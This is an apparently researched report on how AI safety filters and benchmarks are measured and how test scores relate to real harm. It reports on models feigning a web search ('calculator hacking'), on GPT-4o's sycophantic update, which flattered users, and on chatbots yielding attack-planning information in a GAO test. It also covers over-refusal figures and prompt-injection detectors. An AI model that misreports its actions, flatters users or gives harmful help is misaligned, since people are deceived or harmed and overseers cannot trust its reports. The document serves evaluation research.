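The clearest result is the reduction in extra computing, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the system published in 2025. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this comparison is much weaker. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the original system, acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. In the table, refusals fall only from 0.073% for the 2025 design to 0.050% for the final system, which refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The numbers of weaknesses in the last three rows are too small to rank those systems.

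Fewer than one in a hundred of the cases that the probe passed to the second check ended in a refusal, so a first check can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. It should miss few harmful cases, though, because the second check never receives the ones it misses. If the first check catches 95% of harmful cases and the second catches 95% of those, the two together catch only about 90%.

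OpenAI also uses small, high-recall classifiers to find material about subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has a reasoning model review it. Even with this first filter, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some launches. OpenAI sometimes runs the review separately from the conversation. This keeps replies fast, but OpenAI may then intervene only after the user has started reading.

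### Choosing the threshold

As with a data filter, a lower threshold brings more catches and more false alarms. If a score were a true probability of harm, *p*, the best rule would be to block whenever the expected cost of letting the text through is higher than the expected cost of blocking it:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. In practice, scores are often poorly calibrated and nobody knows exactly how much worse a miss is, so developers may set a limit on the false alarm rate instead. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while raising the false alarm rate on real multi-turn conversations by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They set looser limits of 5% on two other test sets.

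The right threshold also varies by product. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter whose categories and sensitivity can change with each request. A bank could make it especially sensitive to fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site could turn off the political category.

The first release of Bielik Guard flagged texts about crime too readily, so the developers recalibrated the threshold for that category. They tested the 0.1B version before and after the change on 3,000 randomly chosen real prompts and on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, 97% of them about crime. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Wróbel and colleagues published.

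| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts flagged | 110 | 85 |
| Flagged prompts that were really harmful | 74 | 66 |
| False alarms | 36 | 19 |
| Precision on real prompts | 67.27% | 77.65% |
| False positive rate on real prompts | 1.20% | 0.63% |
| Recall on the harmful-prompt benchmark | 70.2% | 55.7% |

The change avoided 17 false alarms but caught eight fewer harmful prompts. It was worthwhile if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm (17 ÷ 8 = 2.1). That is plausible for a chatbot that would refuse most of the missed requests anyway, but much less plausible where the filter is the only protection against serious crime. Recall on the real prompts is unknown, because the researchers labelled only those that at least one filter had flagged.

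Wróbel and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the threshold. But the area under the ROC curve on the benchmark also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959, and moving a threshold can't change that figure because it measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases across all possible thresholds. The developers may have rescaled the crime score and kept the threshold at 0.5. Rescaling could lower the area if it is calculated from all five categories pooled together, even if the filter still ranks texts about crime in the same order.

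### When labellers disagree

Disagreement among people about what counts as harmful limits how closely a filter can match their judgments. For *Guarding with Judgment*, two annotators independently chose one of the four responses for each of 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5%. When they disagreed, a filter could match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed about 93%.

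Labellers disagree more about prompts near the boundary, where the threshold matters most. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong filter had got wrong and changed the verdict on whether the prompt was safe for 27.5% of them. The new labellers agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score only from 0.800 to 0.811.

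Language models used as labellers also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the texts in a widely used safety dataset.

More careful reading may not help either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators had called hateful and others merely offensive. In 73.1% of the pairs of annotators who disagreed, both had highlighted largely the same words as evidence, so they probably differed over when an offensive post becomes hateful. None of the three training methods tested recovered accuracy on these posts, although one gave suitably uncertain scores. Bielik Guard has a similar weakness, with an F1 score of 0.63 for hate but 0.89 for self-harm.

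One official might label the message about the part-time job as attempted fraud, and another as a request for help. Further training can't settle which is right. The benefits office has to write a rule for such cases, or choose a response that is acceptable under either reading.

### What over-blocking costs

The prototype in Anthropic's 2025 contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made the chatbot useless to the public. An improved version covering the same dangers refused about 1.74%. Even at a rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them, although some of these refusals would be correct.

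The refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter affected harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than traffic in general. A chemistry student might therefore be refused repeatedly while most people are never refused. On a benefits service, the equivalent group would be people asking about unreported income, overpayments or penalties, who are among those who most need a correct answer. If the chatbot refuses to answer the person with the part-time job, they may put off reporting it, and the debt will grow.

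Too many false alarms can also make a system less safe. Wróbel and colleagues favoured precision over recall because false alarms erode trust and may lead people to turn off safety features. Constant requests for approval have had this effect on some programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that some chose to bypass the agent's permission checks, which left them with no check before a destructive command.

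## Do filter test scores predict performance on real traffic?

Suppose a guardrail filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, it raises 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 99%. The developers then connect it to a public chatbot that receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter again raises 950 correct alarms, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 9,990, so its precision falls to 8.7%.

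The filter works as well in live traffic as it did in the test. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 95, the recall divided by the false positive rate. In the test, those odds started at 1 to 1, and a flag raised them to 95 to 1. In live traffic they start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.5.

The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%, less than a tenth of its current rate, for half of its live alarms to be correct. A test with 1,000 harmless messages is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a filter that met the target would raise about one false alarm and one with twice that rate would raise about two.

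A precision of 8.7% may still be tolerable if a flag only triggers a polite refusal, since 99% of harmless messages get through. It is much harder to accept if staff must read every flagged message, because they will read more than ten harmless ones for each harmful one.

F1 scores from balanced tests can hide such differences. On a half-harmful test set, a filter with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate and one with 88% recall and a 2% false positive rate both have F1 scores of about 0.93. If one message in a thousand were harmful, their precision would be 2.2% and 4.2%, respectively. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, which is mainly about chip design, that their filter came within one F1 point of the strongest open one while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

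Published tests rarely account for how uncommon harm is in real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs of an attack in the records of an agent's tool use. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers also tested their own detectors, one of which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its precision would be about 80% if half of all sessions were attacks, but 7.6% if only 2% were, which is about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

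### Three filters on 3,000 real prompts

The best public example with real traffic comes from Poland. Wróbel and colleagues tested Bielik Guard on 3,000 real prompts and ran several other filters on the same prompts. The counts below are calculated from each filter's precision and the share of prompts it flagged.

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Really harmful | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
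| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 8% |

Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard (another small Polish filter) and Qwen3Guard (a multilingual filter from Alibaba) caught almost the same number of harmful prompts, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms as Bielik Guard. The two versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the other three and still raised hundreds of false alarms.

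Three details of the method limit what these figures can show. The first is that Wróbel and colleagues calculated the "false positive rate" by dividing false positives by all prompts, not just the harmless ones. Bielik Guard's 0.63% is 19 divided by 3,000. Amsterdam's term for this is the false positive share. The difference is small here because nearly all the prompts were harmless, and dividing by those alone would raise Qwen3Guard's figure only from 17.2% to about 18%. If half the prompts in a test set were harmful, dividing by all of them would halve the rate.

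The labels also differ from filter to filter. Two people judged each prompt that at least one filter had flagged, using each filter's own definition of harm, and a third settled disagreements. This makes precision a fair measure of each filter, because a flagged prompt counts as a false alarm only if that filter's own rules allow it. But Qwen3Guard has nine categories of harm and Bielik Guard has five, so the 66 prompts that each caught may not be the same.

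Recall on these prompts is still unknown, but the published figures show that the recalibrated Bielik Guard's is at most 89%, since it caught 66 harmful prompts and the first release caught 74. It could be far lower. Wróbel and colleagues could apparently have reported what share of the known harmful prompts each filter caught, since they had labels for all of them, but they did not.

Bielik Guard also had an advantage in the comparison because its developers ran it and had trained the filter partly on anonymised prompts from Polish language models, the same kind of text as the test. Training on such prompts is a good way to build a filter for Polish users, but the comparison doesn't show how well Bielik Guard would do on other text, such as questions to a benefits office.

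### Why the ranking reversed on other tests

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a rival Polish filter of the same name from the company Billennium. They tested three of the same filters on public benchmarks with much more harmful text. PolyGuard-PL is a Polish set in which about 44% of prompts are harmful (unrelated to the POLY-GUARD test by Kang and colleagues). Gadzi Język is the set of 520 harmful prompts, nearly all about crime, that Bielik Guard's developers also used.

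| Filter | Precision on real prompts | F1 score on PolyGuard-PL | Recall on Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 78% | 0.475 | 67.5% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 32% | 0.816 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 11% | 0.766 | 98.5% |

Bielik Guard came first of these three on real prompts and last on both benchmarks. Górski and colleagues attribute this to how common harm is in each set. A filter that flags readily does well where harm is common, because most of its flags are right, but where harm is rare, most of its flags are false alarms. They conclude that each result is correct for its own kind of traffic and that neither shows that one filter is better overall.

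Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't affect false positive rates, and the two filters' ranking on those also reversed. On real prompts, Bielik Guard wrongly flagged about 0.6% and HerBERT-PL-Guard 4.7%. On the harmless prompts in PolyGuard-PL, Bielik Guard wrongly flagged 19.7% and HerBERT-PL-Guard 7.0%.

At least two other things had changed. Górski and colleagues had fitted new thresholds for Bielik Guard on a balanced dataset, whereas Wróbel and colleagues used the default ones. The labels in PolyGuard-PL also follow the categories that HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained to use, so Bielik Guard is scored as missing a prompt that falls under one of those categories but none of its own.

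A filter's false positive rate also depends on the harmless text it is tested on. With the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in a balanced dataset and 10.2% of the harmless texts in a test about cyberbullying. It also flagged 85.5% of the posts that moderators of a Polish social network had left online, many of which contain swearing and insults. Scientific language has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a fairly easy exam set and 26.05% of those in a much harder one.

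Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector with the attack rate fixed at 2%, varying only the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. To calculate a filter's precision on live traffic, a developer therefore needs to know what the harmless traffic looks like, as well as the filter's recall and the prevalence of harm.

### How a test full of harm spoils the tuning

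A benchmark with hardly any safe text can also mislead developers who use it to set a filter's threshold. When Górski and colleagues set thresholds using Gadzi Język, the best one for the crime category was 0.025, so low that the filter flagged every safe text they later gave it. The same filter had an F1 score of 0.93 on the benchmark, with decisions pooled across all categories.

They then scored a rule that labels every text as crime without reading it. On the part of the benchmark kept for testing, the rule scored 0.910, compared with 0.929 for Baszta and 0.903 for Bielik Guard, tuned in the same way. An unweighted average over the five categories separates the filters from the rule much more clearly, but it depends partly on the vulgar language category, which has only four examples.

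When Górski and colleagues fitted the thresholds on balanced data instead, the share of safe texts that Baszta flagged fell from 100% to 5.5%. Its average score across the categories on Gadzi Język also fell, from 0.700 to 0.496, so the setting that a developer could use in practice scores much worse on the benchmark. Górski and colleagues published both results, which few developers do.

### Has the filter seen the test before?

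A filter may do well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same or very similar texts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of ten filters overall, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Training on the public prompts or similar ones may explain part of this gap, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

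The clearest proof of contamination comes from Baszta's developers, who searched their training data for the texts of six Polish benchmarks. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a carefully labelled set that would otherwise have suited their purpose well. Somebody had added the test items to the training pool as an ordinary source, probably because the labels were so good. On these items, Baszta wrongly flagged only 1.0% of the safe texts and had an F1 score of 0.997 for detecting unsafe ones, but Górski and colleagues discarded the result.

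The search looked for identical texts, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces, so it would miss a paraphrase. It also covered only Baszta's training data, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most other filters. Wróbel and colleagues mention that HerBERT-PL-Guard's training data included Polish translations of PolyGuard. The filter's high score on PolyGuard-PL may therefore be partly due to training on texts in a similar style, even if none of the test prompts were in its training data.

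A large fall in score needs checking before anyone blames memorisation. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with an existing one, protectai-v2. Protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1 on 50 prompts that partly overlapped with public data, and 0 on 200 prompts that they say it had never seen. They take this as evidence that it had memorised public examples.

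There are two problems with this interpretation. Neves and colleagues present the zero as the detector's best result from a search over thresholds. But the 200 prompts were half harmful, and a filter that flags everything scores 0.67 on such a set, so their search can't have covered the full range. (Their own filter scored 0.71, not much better than flagging everything.)

The detector was also being used for a task it was not built for. It is designed to recognise prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions, and an openly harmful request need not contain any. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran the same detector on a separate, larger collection, where it caught none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the indirect injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It therefore did poorly even on part of the task it was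 built for. The fall to zero on harmful requests shows that a perfect score on 50 prompts means very little, but it does not show why the detector failed.

Even if no test item has leaked, a filter can learn patterns particular to the people or software that wrote a dataset. Fomin addresses this by leaving one entire dataset out of training and testing the filter on it. According to Neves and colleagues, Fomin found that the usual method of splitting each dataset into training and test portions can inflate the area under the ROC curve by up to 8.4 points compared with testing on a left-out dataset.

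Abbasi and colleagues found a much larger loss. They trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another, where none did better than chance. One type of detector scored 0.996 out of 1 when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. Within each benchmark, the attacks contained repeated phrases or templates that made them easy to identify, and the detectors had apparently learned to rely on these.

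A language-model monitor scored 0.930 on the second benchmark without training on either, so the attacks there could be recognised without such training. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, the monitor's precision under its standard alert rule would be only 9.6%.

### Which tests do forecast use?

Tests can predict performance in real use reasonably well when they consist of recent traffic that nobody has selected for difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with chatbots, not filters. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked whether it was harmful or deceptive. After the release, they applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations.

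The researchers examined 20 kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, and for the last release they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the last release, assuming no change in any rate from the previous model worked about as well overall.

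Replaying traffic was most useful when the real rate changed substantially. In the 13 comparable cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying traffic predicted the direction 12 times. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as often as a coin toss would. Those prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had chosen them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The sample therefore has to represent ordinary use, and using real messages does not guarantee that.

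The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that if they had tested on an exact copy of the product, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

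Outsiders can't obtain recent private conversations, but older public ones are a partial substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with the participants' consent. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The difference was much greater for newer uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, which hardly existed when people wrote those conversations.

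An input filter should be easier to test in this way than a chatbot. The filter only has to score existing messages, so developers can run a new version on last month's traffic without affecting anyone. Wróbel and colleagues did something close to this with their 3,000 prompts. To learn about recall as well, they would have needed labels for a random sample of the prompts that no filter had flagged. If they had checked 600 of these and found nothing harmful, they could have been 95% confident that every filter had missed the same harmful prompt in no more than about a dozen cases.

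Replaying one million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million, and old messages don't include attackers' attempts to get around a filter that didn't exist yet. OpenAI therefore uses replay to supplement targeted tests, which can examine dangers too rare to show up in ordinary traffic.

Developers can build targeted tests from inputs that differ from the filter's training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model to detect cyber misuse. The researchers deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. For instance, they trained the classifiers without very long inputs and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Such tests can't predict the error rate on real traffic, but they show whether a filter fails when traffic differs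 from its training data.

Developers who must use an artificial test set can also keep harmful examples rare in it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.7% of the examples are harmful. A filter that never flagged anything would be 96.3% accurate on this set, so the researchers instead report precision, recall and F1 for the harmful examples. They also set each filter's threshold on separate data before testing, as a developer would have to before release.

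### What developers report from live systems

Some developers publish figures from real traffic, but usually only the ones that are easy to measure. The simplest is the share of traffic that a filter refuses, because it requires no labels. This share also puts an upper limit on false alarms. Anthropic's newer filter refuses 0.05% of traffic, so even if every refusal were a mistake, its false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues say that refusals and computing requirements had limited the use of the previous system, which suggests that results from live traffic influenced the new design.

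A low refusal rate is not evidence of good recall, since a filter that blocked nothing would refuse 0% of messages. But it can sometimes reveal poor recall. If 0.1% of messages were harmful and a filter refused only 0.05% of all messages, it would miss at least half of the harmful ones. Anthropic's filter covers a narrow set of dangers that may be much rarer than this, so its low refusal rate is not by itself evidence of poor recall.

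Commercial secrecy makes other reports harder to use. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial content filter that rechecks cases flagged by a simpler model. In live use, it released about 20% of the harmless cases that the simpler model had wrongly flagged, and the developers report that its benefits lasted for several months. For compliance reasons, they withhold the number of cases, the exact thresholds and the confidence intervals. They acknowledge that their evidence shows the filter working in practice but doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

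Live use also reveals what the designers left out. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, released a filter on 30 March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 examples, most of them written by its own security staff to meet clients' requirements. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that between April and June, the company's monitoring found harmful messages getting past the filter. Of the six types the researchers selected for further work, three involved new ways of disguising a request and three concerned harmful subjects the filter had not been built to cover. A test set based on the filter's original categories would have had no examples of those subjects, so the filter could have scored 100% on it and still let through every message about them.

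## Does a better safety score mean less harm to people?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed that replaying old conversations can forecast how often a new model's replies will break a rule. But they only counted those replies and did not track what happened to the people who read them.

A system's failure rate can fall without reducing harm. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a month about reporting new earnings. Half are so garbled that nobody acts on them. The other half sound right, and 300 people follow the advice and build up a debt. If a new version removes only the garbled answers, its failure rate halves, but just as many people end up in debt.

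### What lies between an unsafe answer and a harm

Before a bad answer hurts anyone, somebody has to ask the question and the system has to fail. The answer then has to make a difference, either by misleading the person or by giving them something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and they have to act on it. The result can be anything from an annoyance to a death. For one kind of request, the expected harm is roughly:

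expected harm = number of requests × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to harm × average severity

A safety benchmark, which is a set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers, usually measures only the failure rate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

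Yu and colleagues also estimate a harm in money, using a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text when users try to jailbreak it:

- GPT-4 Turbo failed about 0.6% of such tests.
- About 1% of real requests look like jailbreak attempts.
- A medium-sized service might receive 3.65 million requests a year.
- Roughly 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the numbers of US copyright cases and takedown notices.
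- A typical award is $31,591.

Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000. They stress that their estimate is only an illustration. For instance, they had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts seek copyrighted text, so they used the figure for all jailbreak attempts.

The estimate also depends heavily on severity. The $31,591 is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost rises to about $180,000. Using the average award instead of the typical one therefore changes the estimate more than cutting the failure rate to a tenth would.

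### Correcting a score for how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for prevalence:

corrected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences from WildChat. For self-harm, this gives (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or 11 unsafe answers per million requests. For hate and toxicity, it gives (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 = 0.000069, or 69 per million.

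| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated unsafe answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The last two rows follow the paper's appendix, because the table in its main text swaps the refusal rates and results for these categories.

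On the benchmark, the model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. After the correction, the estimated number of unsafe answers is about 1,000 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm. The correction leaves out severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal person could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories, so the higher number doesn't mean that sexual content is the greater danger.

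The correction also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category, but real requests may be much milder or more deceptive. The correction treats every answer that isn't a clear refusal as unsafe, including those that AIR 2024 scores as ambiguous.

A model can fail more test prompts about one subject but give more unsafe replies about another in use, as OpenAI's own figures show. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's results on the company's difficult prompts with its behaviour in real conversations. The model failed 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real conversations, the order was reversed, with 13.7 unsafe replies about violence per 100,000 and 110.2 about sexual content. A likely reason is that sexual content comes up more often than violence in use, though the two sets of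 prompts may also have differed in difficulty.

How many people use a product matters as much as what they ask. Yu and colleagues built a small trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times the Anthropic model's, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. This figure estimates exposure using several assumptions and is not a count of injuries. A parent choosing between the two models would see no difference in their rates of inadequate answers in these scenarios, but a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would have reason to start with OpenAI because more people use its product.

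### Do scores and behaviour in use improve together?

Most developers don't publish enough to answer this question, but Williams and colleagues give OpenAI's test results and real-world rates for three successive releases. The table shows what happened when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1.

| Type of unsafe reply | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
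| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | 23.6 → 13.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 9.4 → 7.2 |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | 5.5 → 5.0 |
| Violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | 11.3 → 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |

The new model did better on the test in all eight categories. In use, five kinds of unsafe reply became less common, the rate for violence hardly changed, and two kinds became more common. Where both the test and use showed improvement, the test was still a poor guide to its size. For prompts about minors, failures fell by 90% on the test, but unsafe replies became only 23% less common in use.

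A ninth category, extremism, is missing from the table because the models never failed those prompts. The test therefore couldn't detect any change, even when the extremism rate in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with the next release. Rates this low are imprecise because they are based on few cases. Over the three releases, results on the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in use in 16 of 27 comparisons, including all of those for hate and harassment.

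### How much depends on the scorer?

All these rates depend on a person or a model deciding that an answer is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much that decision matters. They separated the prompts in five popular benchmarks from the scorers (each a judge model with its instructions, scale and cut-off), then tested all 25 pairings of prompt set and scorer on 13 open-weight models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so every scorer was applied to the same answers.

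The most extreme results came from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, whose own scorer rated about 97% of answers unsafe. The other four scorers rated roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the answers to the same prompts unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the most lenient of the others counts only those with specific harmful details.

The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points with the same prompts and different scorers, and 9.9 points with the same scorer and different prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

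They also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. If two fraud tests both measure willingness to help with fraud, they should rank models more similarly than a fraud test and a malware test from the same benchmark. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.842, slightly above the 0.813 between fraud and other categories within a benchmark. The corresponding figures were 0.290 and 0.685 for privacy, and 0.387 and 0.719 for a category combining hate, harassment and violence. A good privacy score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good privacy score on another.

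The result for fraud is less impressive because the fraud scores may mostly reflect how readily a model complies with any bad request. They ranked the models in nearly the same order as scores for other harms did. Privacy is harder to score because the boundary between acceptable and harmful answers is unclear. When a prompt asked how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, some scorers penalised any substantial explanation and others penalised only practical instructions.

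Benchmarks for agents differ even more in what they measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of what agents have done. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18, but on R-Judge it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest figure of any model.

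If an agent attempts a harmful task but fails to complete it, AgentHarm counts the result as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. Because 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's main score. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Similarly, a filter that blocks every prompt can score well on a benchmark full of harmful ones.

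Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three outside tests, after adjusting for each model's general knowledge. The only strong relationship was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising. The researchers state that none of the three tests estimates harm in real use.

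### What happens when a person uses the answer?

The best evidence on this step comes from medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

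When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high for people without a chatbot as for those with one. Chatbot users were no better than the others at choosing where to seek help.

The information was lost at two points. First, people often left out important symptoms or the model misunderstood them, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, when a model did mention one, many people failed to pick it out from the other suggestions, about two-thirds of which were wrong. Small differences in wording could also lead to dangerous advice. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told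 to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted this. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while people using it for that condition scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results for each problem were unrelated to those of real people.

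The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to read carefully. But the experiment shows how much a person's decision can differ from a model's answer. Some unsafe answers could also be less dangerous than they look, because a person who can't make good use of correct advice may also struggle to follow harmful instructions.

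### Two failures that tests did not prevent

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in tests on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

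None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so OpenAI was using users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether it was ready.

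OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the update, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither account estimates how many of them the update harmed. Most users may well have been merely irritated, while a few made bad decisions about their health or relationships, but nobody has published the figures needed to find out.

The other case involves deliberate misuse. In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help somebody plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

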